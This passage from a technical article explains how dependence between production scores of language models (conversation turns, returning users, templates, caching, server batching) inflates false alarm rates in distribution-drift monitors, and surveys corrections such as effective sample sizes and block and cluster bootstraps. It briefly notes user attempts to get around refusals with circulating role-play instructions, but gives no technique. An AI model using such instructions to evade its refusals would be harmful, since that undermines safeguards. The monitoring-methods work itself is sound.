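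Comparing two samples does not cancel the effect. In *Quantitative Analysis of LISA Pathfinder Test Mass Noise* (2011), a study of noise measurements for a space mission, the standard threshold was unfair when the test compared correlated data with a theoretical distribution. When it compared two data series, the standard and simulated thresholds were practically equal. The paper explains this by the equal degree of correlation in both series. That explanation does not carry over to a reference sample and a window that are independent of each other, because their errors add:

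Var(Fₘ(x) − Gₙ(x)) = (V/m + V/n) F(x)(1 − F(x)),

where V is the variance inflation in both samples. The whole variance grows by V, just as it does with a known reference. If the 10,000 reference scores were independent and only the window had an inflation of 2.3, the overall factor would still be 2.2, since most of the error comes from the window.

### Scores that come in clusters

Dependence often comes from groups rather than from the order of the queries. Suppose that the 1,000 answers in a window go to 100 users who ask ten questions each. Let ρ be the correlation between two events "this answer scores at most x" for the same user, and suppose that different users are independent. Each score is correlated with the k − 1 others in its cluster and with no others, so the variance inflation is

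V = 1 + (k − 1)ρ.

Survey statisticians call this factor the *design effect*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety benchmarks, where many prompts come from the same few templates. With ρ = 0.1, the inflation is 1.9 for clusters of ten and 3.4 for clusters of 25. The next table shows how these values change the actual false alarm rate of a test with a stated rate of 5%. Its rates are large-sample approximations.

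| Dependence | Variance inflation at the median | False alarm rate, whole bridge scaled | False alarm rate, smooth Gaussian dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, correlation 0.5 | 2.3 | 40% | 21% |
| Clusters of 10, ρ = 0.1 | 1.9 | 29% | 16% |
| Clusters of 25, ρ = 0.1 | 3.4 | 65% | 30% |

For clusters, scaling the whole bridge is exact if one user in ten repeatedly sends the same question and gets the same grade each time, while the other users' grades are unrelated. The last column applies instead when users' tendencies towards high or low scores are normally distributed. Real traffic may well contain both kinds of dependence.

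The formula assumes clusters of equal size. If sizes differ, using the average for k underestimates the variance inflation, because large clusters contain most of the correlated pairs. The correct k is then the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of scores. Suppose 90 users ask five questions each and ten users ask 55 each. The average is still ten, but k is 32.5 and the variance inflation is 4.15 instead of 1.9. A few heavy users or one automated script can therefore cause most of the error.

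Repeated sampling of the same prompt also creates clusters. Kaur gives an older example from the model card of Anthropic's Claude 2. The evaluation drew five responses to each of 328 prompts, for a total of 1,640. According to the card, four prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal, and the model failed on one of them in about half of the samples. Five responses to the same prompt are not five independent observations. If ρ were 0.5, the 1,640 responses would carry as much information as about 547 independent ones. The card does not include a count of harmful responses, so the rate per response cannot be calculated.

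Clustering also affects tests based on simple counts. The alarm described earlier, which triggers at 16 or more harmful answers in 1,000, has a false alarm rate of 4.8% if the answers are independent. With clusters of ten and ρ = 0.1, the rate rises to roughly 10%. Kaur warns against correcting such a test by putting the reduced sample size into a binomial formula. That matches the variance of the count but not the rest of its distribution, so Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the probability of harm varies from cluster to cluster.

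### Why one effective sample size is not enough

The *effective sample size* is the actual number of scores divided by the variance inflation. It is a convenient summary for a single average or proportion, but the Kolmogorov distance involves the whole curve, and the variance inflation can differ along it. In the Gaussian autoregression with correlation 0.5, a window of 1,000 scores has these effective sizes:

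| Quantity | Variance inflation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.0 | 333 |
| Share below the median | 2.3 | 433 |
| Share below the 10th percentile | 1.9 | 530 |
| Share below the 1st percentile | 1.35 | 739 |

Applying the average's factor of 3 to the distribution function would overcorrect at every point, most of all in the tails. This pattern is specific to Gaussian dependence, in which extreme values have little tendency to occur together. In the series of repeated scores, the factor is 3 at every point.

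Scores can be uncorrelated and still be strongly dependent. Suppose the assistant goes through some phases in which its answers are either very good or very bad, and others in which they are all middling. With probability 0.9, each score lies as many percentiles from the median as the previous score, and otherwise its distance is drawn afresh. Each score is equally likely to fall above or below the median, independently of the other scores. If the score distribution is symmetric, the correlation between any two scores is zero, because one score gives no information about which side of the median another will be on.

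A calculation based on correlations gives an effective sample size of the full 1,000, which is correct for the average score and the share of scores below the median. But the variance inflation is 7 at the lower quartile and 9 at the 10th percentile. A window that happens to fall in a few extreme phases has too many scores at both ends. The false alarm rate of the nominal 5% test is at least 80%.

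Stock returns behave similarly, and Chicheportiche and Bouchaud tested their theory on simulated returns. Each return was a random normal number multiplied by a volatility whose logarithm followed an autoregression, keeping 88% of its value from one day to the next. They generated 350 series of 2,500 days and tested each one against the distribution that had actually produced it, so every rejection was false. The usual Kolmogorov–Smirnov distribution gave p-values that were much too small.

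They then replaced the Brownian bridge with a Gaussian curve that had the covariance implied by the model. To simulate this curve, they divided the interval from 0 to 1 into a grid, broke the covariance down into independent components and multiplied each component by a random normal number. Repeating this many times gave a new distribution for the largest gap. The p-values based on it were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. They confirmed this with another Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the 350 p-values. The textbook distribution was appropriate for this test because the simulated series were independent.

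The experiment supports the covariance formula and shows that the textbook threshold fails even though the returns are uncorrelated. It is a less encouraging guide to practice, because the researchers knew the exact dependence and an operator would have to estimate it.

Chicheportiche and Bouchaud also compared the new distribution with the usual one at every percentile. The ratio between the two varied, so the effective sample size depends on the false alarm rate too. The LISA Pathfinder study restored a fair test by using an effective number of data points in the usual formula. This can work for one kind of dependence and one false alarm rate, but the number has to be found by simulating that case.

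### Negative dependence

Dependence can also make the test too conservative. In an autoregression with a correlation of −0.5, a high score tends to follow a low one, so chance deviations partly cancel. The variance inflation is 0.55 at the median, and the false alarm rate falls below 1%.

For a more extreme case, suppose the assistant alternates strictly between two queues, an easy one whose answers always score above the median and a hard one whose answers always score below it. Apart from this alternation, the scores are independent. Exactly half the scores then fall below the median in every window with an even number of answers. The error curve consists of two separate Brownian bridges, one for each half of the distribution, both pinned at the median. Each is smaller than the usual bridge by a factor of √2, and the false alarm rate is 0.25%.

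With a known reference, the correct 5% threshold for these queues would be 0.033 instead of the textbook 0.043. An operator who used the textbook value would rarely get false alarms but would miss detectable changes. *SiZer for time series* (2007), which describes a method for finding trends in correlated data, notes that negative correlation is rare in practice. But an operator can create it by sampling a fixed number of answers from each topic or user group every day.

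### Long-range dependence

The results above require the sum in Ψ to converge as the window grows. Under *long-range dependence*, correlations decay so slowly that their sum is infinite. *The Empirical Process of some Long-Range Dependent Sequences* (Dehling and Taqqu, 1989) studies scores that are functions of an underlying Gaussian series Z₁, Z₂, …, where the correlation between values t steps apart falls roughly like t⁻ᴰ, with D between 0 and 1. If D = 0.5, the correlation is about 0.1 between answers 100 steps apart and 0.01 between answers 10,000 steps apart.

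Their argument splits the error at each point into parts of different sizes. In the simplest case, the score is the Gaussian value itself. Whether Zᵢ lies at or below x can be expanded as

1{Zᵢ ≤ x} − Φ(x) = −φ(x)Zᵢ + smaller-order terms in the average,

where Φ is the normal distribution function and φ the bell-shaped normal density. The remaining terms are polynomials in Zᵢ, starting with Zᵢ² − 1, and their correlations die out faster. Once one averages over many scores, the first term dominates at every x simultaneously:

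Fₙ(x) − Φ(x) ≈ −φ(x) × (average of Z₁, …, Zₙ).

The random part on the right no longer depends on x, so the limit is a single normal random number multiplied by a fixed bell curve, rather than an irregular bridge. Dehling and Taqqu call this step a uniform reduction principle. According to *Change-point tests under local alternatives for long-range dependent processes* (2015), such principles have since become the main tool for data of this kind.

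The error also shrinks more slowly than usual, like n^(−D/2) instead of n^(−1/2), so if D = 0.5, halving it takes 16 times as many scores instead of four. The textbook threshold falls much faster than the error, so a larger window raises the false alarm rate, whereas with short-range dependence it leaves the rate unchanged. With a known reference distribution and D = 0.5, the false alarm rate of the nominal 5% test is at least about 50% for 100 scores, 70% for 1,000 and 83% for 10,000.

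If the whole score distribution moved up or down by a small amount, its distribution function would change by that amount multiplied by −φ(x) or φ(x), which has the same bell shape as the limiting curve. Within one window, a chance excursion of a long-memory series therefore looks exactly like a small real shift, and no threshold can separate the two. The operator may learn more by waiting to see whether the scores return to their earlier level.

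The limit can be non-normal. If the score is the square of the Gaussian value, the first term of the expansion vanishes and the second dominates. The error is then a fixed curve multiplied by a non-normal random number. This happens only if D is below 0.5. Squaring weakens the correlations, so for larger D their sum is finite again.

Taufer (2018), in *A note on the empirical process of strongly dependent stable random variables*, shows that, for heavy-tailed scores with long memory, the suitably scaled Kolmogorov distance behaves like a constant times the absolute value of a normal random number. This simple limit has the advantage that a threshold needs only the normal table. In 5,000 simulations per setting, tests with a nominal rate of 5% had actual false alarm rates between 4.4% and 7.3% at 2,048 observations. With 128 observations and the slowest decay, D = 0.2, the rate reached 10.4%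 in one setting. Taufer used the true D in these simulations, but an operator would have to estimate both D and the scaling constant.

Chicheportiche and Bouchaud also tried their short-range correction on a long-memory series, using the Cramér–von Mises test, which averages the squared gap instead of taking the largest gap. With 1,500 observations per series, the uncorrected p-values clustered near zero. The correction spread them out considerably but did not make them uniform.

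The same problem appears in real data, the daily returns of 376 large American companies over 1,256 trading days. The returns had only a weak, negative correlation that lasted a few days, so a formula based on correlation alone would have implied that the data held more information than independent returns. But the size of the movements remained correlated for an estimated 1,467 days, longer than the whole data set. With this dependence taken into account, scaled distances of 2 to 3, which are extremely improbable under the textbook distribution, were compatible with no change.

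Chicheportiche and Bouchaud describe such a series as a succession of regimes that last for widely varying lengths of time. A sample represents the full distribution only if it contains each regime several times. In the running example, the 10,000 reference scores cover ten days, which may all belong to one regime of users and topics. The next regime would then raise an alarm even if the assistant and the judge had not changed, and taking more scores from the same ten days would not prevent the alarm.

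## How dependent the queries to deployed models are

A correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring scores can raise a nominal 5% false alarm rate to between 21% and 57%, so an operator needs to know how strong such correlations are in live traffic. Several sources can produce these correlations at once. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that each answer affects the user's next prompt, and that requests can share a user, an incident, a snapshot of the documents the model searches, a cache or a route through the servers. Zhao does not measure these effects. Existing measurements cover one source at a time, and most come from studies with other aims.

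### Turns within a conversation

A model usually reads the earlier turns of a conversation before it answers, and the user's next message responds to that answer. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured the resulting dependence in 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini or Claude. They contain 11,639 turn pairs, each consisting of a message and its reply. For each of 66 metrics, Schessl calculated the lag-1 correlation, which is the correlation between a value and the one before it, within every conversation and then averaged the results. The effective sample size follows from

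n_eff = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ),

where ρ is that average. This is the formula for the mean of a first-order autoregression. The last column of the table converts the effective sizes into half-widths of a 95% band around the empirical distribution function, 1.358/√n_eff. With independent turn pairs, the half-width would be 0.013.

| Type of metric | Lag-1 correlation | Effective sample size | Half-width |
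|---|---|---|---|
| Running sums | 0.928 | 435 | 0.065 |
| Averages over the last 20 turns | 0.910 | 549 | 0.058 |
| Features of wording and structure | 0.500 | 3,880 | 0.022 |
| Compression-based distances | 0.105 | 9,426 | 0.014 |
| Change in meaning since the last turn | 0.057 | 10,394 | 0.013 |

The band for the running sums should be five times as wide as the textbook band. An alarm set at 0.013 would go off almost every time if the dependence scaled the whole Brownian bridge, and at least half the time if the scores followed a Gaussian autoregression. A half-width of about 0.054 would be enough in the Gaussian case.

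Running sums and moving averages are extreme cases because each value is calculated partly from earlier ones. A monitoring score comes from a single output, so the features of wording and structure are a better guide. Schessl predicts lag-1 correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 for safety classifiers that grade each turn, based on the type of metric rather than measurements. By the same formula, correlations in that range would require a band 1.4 to 2 times as wide as the textbook one.

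Schessl also tested whether the metrics were associated with labels, such as manipulation, that a language model had assigned to the turns. Treating all turn pairs as independent gave 81 significant associations. Only 47 remained significant both with the effective sample size and when Schessl resampled whole conversations. The other 34 may still be real, because a smaller effective sample also makes real associations harder to detect. Schessl also applied the correction to 152 conversations and checked the associations in a separate set of 50. Of the associations that survived the correction, 57% replicated, compared with 30% of those that did not. Strong associations are more likely both to survive a correction and to replicate, so this difference supports the method only modestly.

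The lag-1 correlation poorly predicted which associations survived. For the manipulation label, the compression-based metrics lost both of their associations despite a correlation of only 0.11, while the moving averages kept all three. One possible reason is that Schessl's correlations describe how turns vary around their own conversation's average. If some conversations score high throughout and others low, the turns form clusters, but the lag-1 correlation within each conversation can still be zero. Resampling whole conversations captures these differences. However, it treats conversations by the same person as independent, and five users are too few to estimate reliably how much users differ.

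The formula also assumes a stable average and correlations that decay geometrically. Running sums behave more like a random walk, so the figure of 435 is rough. Schessl claims that dependence in conversations always inflates significance, but this is not true of negatively correlated scores. Following Schessl's advice to analyse changes between turns can produce such scores, because neighbouring changes have a correlation of −0.5 when the original values are independent.

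A live log mixes turns from many conversations, which makes the dependence hard to see. Suppose that the 1,000 answers in a day's window come from 100 conversations of ten turns each, and that the correlation within a conversation is 0.5 between neighbouring turns, 0.25 at a gap of two, and so on. The variance of the average grade is then 2.6 times as large as with independent answers, whatever their order in the log. If the conversations are thoroughly mixed, neighbouring entries have an average correlation of only about 0.002. An operator who put that value into the formula would get an effective sample size of 997 instead of 385.

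### Users who return

The best evidence on users comes from Kireyev (2026), who estimated in *RAW* how much a refusal changes the chance that a user will continue the conversation. Part of the data came from WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free public chatbot that ran OpenAI's models. WildChat records a hashed IP address for each conversation, which Kireyev used to identify users.

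In the largest sample, 92.9% of 36,410 conversations came from addresses that appeared more than once. The following table covers the seven samples of conversations whose first message a moderation system rated as at least slightly risky. The last column gives the ratio of the estimate's standard error when conversations are clustered by address to its standard error when all conversations are treated as independent. Kireyev reports the factor of 6.55, and the others are ratios of the rounded confidence intervals.

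| Model | Conversations | Conversations per address | From repeated addresses | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 29,936 | 3.0 | 76% | 6.55 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 | 36,410 | 8.1 | 93% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 21,400 | 5.4 | 88% | 2.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024 | 24,769 | 6.7 | 92% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19,231 | 4.5 | 80% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20,690 | 20.3 | 96% | 1.3 |
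| GPT-4o | 14,966 | 1.4 | 34% | 1.2 |

The share of repeated addresses does not predict how much dependence increases the standard error. GPT-4.1-mini has the highest share but one of the smallest increases. GPT-3.5-turbo has the largest increase, although it averages only three conversations per address. Its standard error is 6.55 times as large, so its variance is 43 times as large. Dependence within addresses cannot multiply the variance by more than the number of conversations from the busiest address, so at least one address must have supplied 43 or more.

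These factors do not transfer directly to a distribution function. Kireyev's estimate compares what users did after a refusal with what a statistical model predicted they would have done otherwise. It weights conversations by their estimated probability of refusal, so a few heavily weighted conversations can dominate it. An empirical distribution function gives every score the same weight. Its variance inflation on the same logs could be much smaller than 43 or, for some scores, larger.

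The samples also differ from ordinary traffic. Kireyev notes that WildChat's users are disproportionately enthusiasts and testers, and the risky prompts were oversampled. In two samples of general traffic, clustering by address widened the confidence intervals by a factor of only about 1.2. Addresses are also imperfect identifiers, because people in an office may share one and one person may use several.

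### Retries, templates and agents

A refusal can lead to more requests of the same kind. In the GPT-3.5-turbo sample, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated the request or tried to get around the refusal. Users also sent empty messages to prompt the model to answer again, and these made up 41% of all messages after a refusal. If the operator's score is a refusal probability, one determined user can therefore produce a long run of high scores.

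Users also resubmit the same prompt in new conversations. In the largest sample, one prompt appeared word for word in ten conversations, and the model refused it nine times and answered it once. Repeated prompts therefore tend to produce similar but not always identical scores.

Queries from different users can be dependent because people copy the same text. WildChat contains many versions of circulating role-play instructions meant to stop the model from refusing. Kireyev also grouped conversations by nearly identical first messages, regardless of who sent them. In the GPT-4o sample, this multiplied the standard error by about 1.7, compared with 1.2 for grouping by address, so shared prompts mattered more there than returning users.

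Software agents are likely to strengthen this effect, because an agent may send one template hundreds of times with small changes. Benchmarks built from templates suggest how large the correlations could be. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correctness of a model's answers to questions on the same rule has a correlation of about 0.9, which widens the confidence interval for its accuracy from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, the 20 responses to each prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 responses in total carried as much information as 407 independent ones.

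Suppose an agent sends 200 of a day's 1,000 requests from one template, the correlation between their scores is 0.258, and all other scores are independent. The variance inflation for that day is then about 11. This figure holds if the agent uses a new template each day. If it sent the same 200 requests daily, the reference sample would contain them too, and they would add much less to the difference between the two samples.

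### Time of day and shared events

A news story or a billing error can make many unconnected users ask about the same thing within a few hours. The mix of users also changes with the time of day. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) cites earlier research that found people use conversational models most during working hours and on weekdays. A window that covers a whole day averages out the daily cycle, but an hourly window does not. A reference sample collected over ten days includes three days of the week twice, so an operator would do better to collect it over whole weeks.

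Tschisgale and Wulff tested whether the performance of the model itself varies over time. They gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months, and graded the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. They found no long-term trend, but attributed 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly rhythms, with a difference of 0.139 between the highest and lowest points. They suggest that providers may save computing power at busy times, though the study could not test this.

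Their own figures make such a large rhythm doubtful. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers would have a variance of 0.260²/10, or 0.0068. The published results imply an actual variance of about 0.0069, so a rhythm could account for little of it. The analysis also applied a 5% threshold separately to each of 87 frequencies. About four should have exceeded it by chance, and six did.

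A smaller effect could still matter for monitoring. A correlation of 0.001 between answers given at the same time would double the variance of the average over a window of 1,000 answers. The same correlation would raise the variance of a ten-answer average by less than 1%, an increase too small for this study to have detected.

Other repeated tests found no clear pattern. *GardenBench* (2026) ran the same tasks every day in the second half of August 2026. All models fluctuated slightly from day to day, the two DeepSeek V4 models most, but none became consistently better or worse. In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), GPT-4.1 responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using it, while its average performance stayed relatively stable over five days. All these tests repeat fixed tasks, so they cannot show how much scores change when users and topics change.

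### Caches, retrieval and the serving system

Some services store answers and reuse them for matching requests, so those requests receive identical scores. In a system that searches documents before answering, an outdated page affects every answer that draws on it until the operator updates the collection. Reused answers and shared documents both create groups of related scores among users who have nothing else in common.

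The servers can also affect an answer. To use their hardware efficiently, they process several requests together in a batch, and requests join and leave it while the model is generating text. *CoRun* (2026) explains that the shape of a batch depends on when requests arrive, how long the prompts are and how far each answer has progressed. The software uses this shape to decide how to split up the calculations and in which order to add numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. If two candidate words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. The same prompt can therefore produce different text even when the user fixes the random seed.

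*The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that a user's prompt often shares a batch with prompts from strangers. According to *Vosti* (2026), an answer may also depend on whether the server kept its earlier calculations for a conversation or had to repeat them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note that successive requests may go to different processors. They sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks, and the log probabilities of the next token fluctuated around their averages.

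Operators can stop batching from affecting outputs by using calculations that give the same result whatever else is in the batch, but these are slower. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one such method reached 194 trillion operations per second in matrix multiplication, compared with 527 trillion for the standard method. The paper suggests that this lower speed may be why operators use reproducible generation mainly for debugging and verification.

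Individual answers can vary without being correlated. Rounding differences probably raise some scores and lower others, so they may add little to the error of a distribution function. Changes that affect many answers at once are more serious. If a provider sends requests to a smaller or compressed model whenever traffic is heavy, a possibility Chauvin and colleagues mention, many scores can move together for an hour and then return. An operator who regards this switching as normal has to treat it as a source of dependence, while one who does not would want it to raise an alarm.

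### The missing measurement

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much dependence between queries inflates the variance of an empirical distribution function computed from a language model's production traffic. The closest work uses other data. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, studied how clusters affect the share of scores below a cutoff, which is the value of the distribution function at that cutoff.

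In one experiment, Noonan scored 14,041 sentences from 946 documents with a language model that recognises names. A sample of about 1,000 sentences, drawn as whole documents, carried as much information about the median as 217 independent sentences, and as much about the 95th percentile as 621. The variance inflation at the median was therefore 4.6, which is enough on its own to raise the false alarm rate of a nominal 5% test to at least 20%. In a data set of 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions, the effective sample size was about 1,300 near the 89th percentile, after Noonan broke ties at random.

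Noonan also found scores that were nearly uncorrelated but still dependent, in a set of 11,873 questions about 1,204 paragraphs. The estimated correlation between scores for the same paragraph was −0.003, but the correlation between indicators of whether each score was above the 90th percentile was 0.064. An operator who checked only the correlation between scores would have missed the dependence within paragraphs.

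WildChat would allow a similar measurement on real conversations, because it contains the text, time and address of each one. An analyst could grade the answers and calculate the variance inflation at each grade. The result would describe only one public chatbot, so other operators would still need to examine their own logs.

### What the logs must record

Zhao recommends that, as far as privacy allows, logs preserve the boundaries and order of conversations, the rules for resetting their context, and identifiers for related requests and the state of the service. The table applies this advice to the sources of dependence described above.

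| Source of dependence | What to record with each score |
|---|---|
| Earlier turns | Conversation identifier, turn number and any reset of the context |
| Returning users | A pseudonym that stays the same across conversations |
| Templates, agents and retries | The sending application, and an identifier for groups of nearly identical prompts |
| Time and shared events | Exact time, and the incident if there is one |
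| Caches and retrieval | Whether the answer came from a cache, and the version of the document collection |
| Serving system | Versions of the model and software, and the server or route |

Zhao also advises recording the judge's version separately. Outside auditors may see only some of this information. For example, a provider's API does not normally show which other requests shared a batch.

Most of the dependence can go undetected when identifiers are missing. LMSYS-Chat-1M, the other collection that Kireyev used, has no user identifiers or times, so Kireyev could group its conversations only by similar prompts. This grouping barely changed the confidence intervals, but that result does not show that the conversations were nearly independent. In the GPT-3.5-turbo sample from WildChat, grouping by similar prompts multiplied the standard error by about 3.7, compared with 6.55 for grouping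 by address.

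## Estimating the dependence and resetting the threshold

An operator whose logs identify users and conversations can estimate how dependent the scores are and raise the threshold accordingly. The simplest correction multiplies the textbook threshold by a single number. More accurate corrections simulate thousands of samples with the same dependence and measure how much they differ by chance.

### Dividing by the variance inflation

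The quickest repair replaces each sample size in the textbook formula with an effective one. If V is the variance inflation in both samples, the 5% threshold becomes

1.358 √(V/n + V/m),

which is √V times the old one. To estimate V at a value x when scores cluster by user, the operator adds up the deviations 1{X ≤ x} − Gₙ(x) over each user's scores and computes

V(x) ≈ Σ (user's total)² / (n Gₙ(x)(1 − Gₙ(x))), summed over users.

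V(x) is near 1 if all scores are independent. It is larger if some users consistently get low grades and others high ones, because the deviations within each total then reinforce one another.

In the formula based on neighbouring scores, Schessl set the number of conversations as the minimum effective sample size. The 202 conversations came from only five users, so this minimum may be too high.

The variance inflation differs along the curve, so the result depends on which quantity the operator uses to estimate V. The table shows this for the running example and the Gaussian autoregression with correlation 0.5. The table's false alarm rates are large-sample approximations.

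| V estimated from | V | Threshold | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0.045 | 21% |
| Share below the median | 2.3 | 0.068 | about 2% |
| Average score | 3 | 0.078 | under 1% |

The correct threshold is about 0.060, so both corrections set it too high and make the test miss some changes it could have detected. Setting it too low is more serious. In the earlier example of an assistant with phases of extreme answers, both the average and the median give V = 1, so the threshold stays at 0.045 and at least 80% of unchanged windows raise an alarm. Using the largest V(x) over a range of grades avoids this, and any error usually makes the threshold too high rather than too low.

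### Keeping fewer scores

The operator can discard scores until little dependence remains, instead of correcting for it. Keeping every fifth score of the same autoregression lowers the correlation between neighbours from 0.5 to 0.03, which makes the textbook threshold nearly right. But this leaves only 200 scores in the window and 2,000 in the reference sample, so the threshold is 0.101, whereas 0.060 would suffice with all the data.

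Keeping only one score per user can raise the threshold even more. Suppose each user contributes ten scores to a sample, with a correlation of 0.1 between them. Keeping one score from each user leaves 100 in the window and 1,000 in the reference sample, which gives a threshold of 0.142, whereas 0.062 would be enough with all the scores. Such drastic thinning makes sense only when each user's scores are nearly identical.

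Sampling one score per user also changes what the test measures. In the earlier example of 90 light and ten heavy users, the heavy users make up 10% of users but account for 55% of the answers. If an update shifts only the heavy users' mean score by 0.2, the mean over all answers shifts by 0.11. In a sample with one score per user, the mean shifts by 0.02, which the test would almost certainly miss.

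### Simulating the limiting curve

Chicheportiche and Bouchaud obtained a correct threshold by simulating Gaussian curves with a known covariance. An operator can do the same with an estimated covariance. For each user, the totals used to estimate V(x) form a curve as x varies. The operator multiplies each user's curve by an independent standard normal number, adds the results and divides by n. This gives a random curve with exactly the estimated covariance. The operator does this separately for the window and the reference sample, subtracts one curve from the other and records the largest absolute value of the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the 95th percentile of these values is the threshold.

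Doukhan, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *Dependent wild bootstrap for the empirical process*, proved that a similar method works for a single sequence of scores. They give each score a normal multiplier and correlate the multipliers of nearby scores. In the simplest version, multipliers t places apart have correlation exp(−t/l), and the operator has to choose l, the distance over which the method preserves dependence.

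Chicheportiche and Bouchaud also give a shortcut for cases where one source of variation, such as a single busy topic, dominates the error. The error curve is then approximately a fixed shape multiplied by one normally distributed random number, and the 5% threshold is 1.96 times the error's largest standard deviation at any point on the curve.

### Resampling blocks of consecutive scores

The *block bootstrap*, which Künsch introduced in 1989, builds artificial samples from the observed scores. *On the Blockwise Bootstrap for Empirical Processes for Stationary Sequences* (Peligrad, 1998) describes a version in which the operator joins the end of the sequence to its beginning, picks random starting points and copies a block of l consecutive scores from each until the new sample has n scores. The scores within a block keep their original order and therefore their dependence.

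The operator then computes the distance between the new sample's distribution function, G*ₙ, and that of the original window:

D* = supₓ |G*ₙ(x) − Gₙ(x)|.

With a known reference distribution, the threshold is the 95th percentile of D* over many resamples. D* has to be measured from Gₙ, not from the reference, so that it contains only sampling error. If an update has opened a gap of 0.12 between the window and the reference, every resample of the window contains that gap too. Distances from the reference would then vary around 0.12 or more, and the threshold would be too high for the alarm to go off.

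Two papers from 1994 proved that the block bootstrap works in large samples. Bühlmann (1994), in *Blockwise Bootstrapped Empirical Process for Stationary-Sequences*, showed that the resampled error curve converges to the same Gaussian curve as the real one if the blocks grow without limit but somewhat more slowly than √n. The proof also covers outputs with several scores. Naik-Nimbalkar and Rajarshi (1994), in *Validity of Blockwise Bootstrap for Empirical Processes with Stationary Observations*, proved convergence in a weaker or stronger sense depending on the block length. Peligrad later relaxed the mixing condition and also points to a sequence whose average does not become normal as the sample grows, although its block bootstrap does, so a well-behaved bootstrap does not prove that the threshold is right.

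An operator with 1,000 scores cannot choose a block length from these theorems alone. With blocks of length l, a resample preserves only a fraction 1 − t/l of the covariance between scores t places apart, and none once t reaches l. With blocks of ten, the variance inflation of the average comes out as 2.6 instead of 3 when the correlation between neighbouring scores is 0.5, and as 7.8 instead of 25 when it is 0.924.

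Chandy and colleagues tried the method on series of 100 to 800 observations, with blocks of about n^(1/3), or five to ten observations. They tested whether each series came from a normal distribution with unspecified mean and variance. The procedure therefore refits the normal curve to every resample and subtracts the average deviation between the resamples and their fitted curves. They used seven levels of dependence and generated 10,000 series for each setting. All the series were normal, so every rejection was false. The table shows the rejection rates for a nominal 5% test.

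| Correlation between neighbours | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 400 | n = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.924 | 14.7% | 12.8% | 10.2% | 8.8% |
| −0.707 | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| −0.383 | 5.5% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 0 | 5.5% | 5.3% | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| 0.383 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 0.707 | 7.3% | 6.9% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| 0.924 | 17.1% | 17.3% | 14.2% | 12.2% |

The test rejects at close to its stated rate for correlations up to about 0.4 at every sample size. For correlations of about 0.7, Chandy and colleagues recommend at least 400 observations. At a correlation of 0.924, even 800 are too few, and the error is proportionally larger at stricter significance levels. For example, a nominal 1% test rejected 3.5% of the series. Results for gamma-distributed data were almost the same.

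These figures are probably too optimistic for drift monitoring. Positive dependence mostly shifts the whole sample up or down, and refitting the mean removes much of that shift. A monitor compares the window with a fixed reference, so the shift remains. Doukhan and colleagues simulated this harder case by testing autoregressive series against a fixed normal curve. With a correlation of 0.7, 960 observations and blocks of ten, the block bootstrap had a false alarm rate of 10.2%, compared with 6.2% in the closest setting of Chandy and colleagues.

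Longer blocks helped. The next table gives Doukhan and colleagues' false alarm rates for 960 observations. They ran 1,000 simulations per setting, so differences of one or two percentage points may be due to chance.

| Correlation | Dependence ignored | Blocks of 8 | Blocks of 15 | Blocks of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| 0.5 | 25.4% | 8.0% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| 0.7 | 44.5% | 11.6% | 7.4% | 6.7% |

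Their correlated multipliers performed about as well as blocks. Blocks can also be too long. With 240 observations, blocks of 30 produced a false alarm rate of 9.5% even for independent data, because each resample then consists of only eight blocks. A single block as long as the window reproduces the window exactly, so every D* is zero and any gap raises an alarm. Chandy and colleagues used a standard automatic rule to choose the length, and the blocks were often too long, sometimes longer than the series.

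Using blocks can matter even when the correlation is negligible. Chandy and colleagues tested whether four years of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index followed a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. Neighbouring returns were almost uncorrelated, but the p-value was 0.061 with blocks and 0.022 with a bootstrap that ignored the order of the data. At the 5% level, the test therefore rejects the distribution only when the bootstrap ignores order.

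For a live log, blocks of consecutive entries are usually the wrong unit to resample. In the earlier example of 100 thoroughly mixed conversations, two turns of the same conversation rarely fall in the same block of ten, so the block bootstrap would give a variance inflation of about 1.01 instead of 2.6.

### Resampling whole users

The *cluster bootstrap* resamples all of a user's scores together, wherever they appear in the log. For a reference sample and a window, it works as follows.

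1. Group the scores in each sample by user. Compute the distribution functions Fₘ and Gₙ and the observed distance D.
2. Draw reference users at random with replacement, as many as the reference sample contains. Collect all their reference scores, counting a user's scores twice if the draw picks that user twice. Call the resulting distribution function F*ₘ.
3. Do the same with the window's users and scores to obtain G*ₙ.
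4. Compute the centred distance D* = supₓ |(F*ₘ(x) − Fₘ(x)) − (G*ₙ(x) − Gₙ(x))|.
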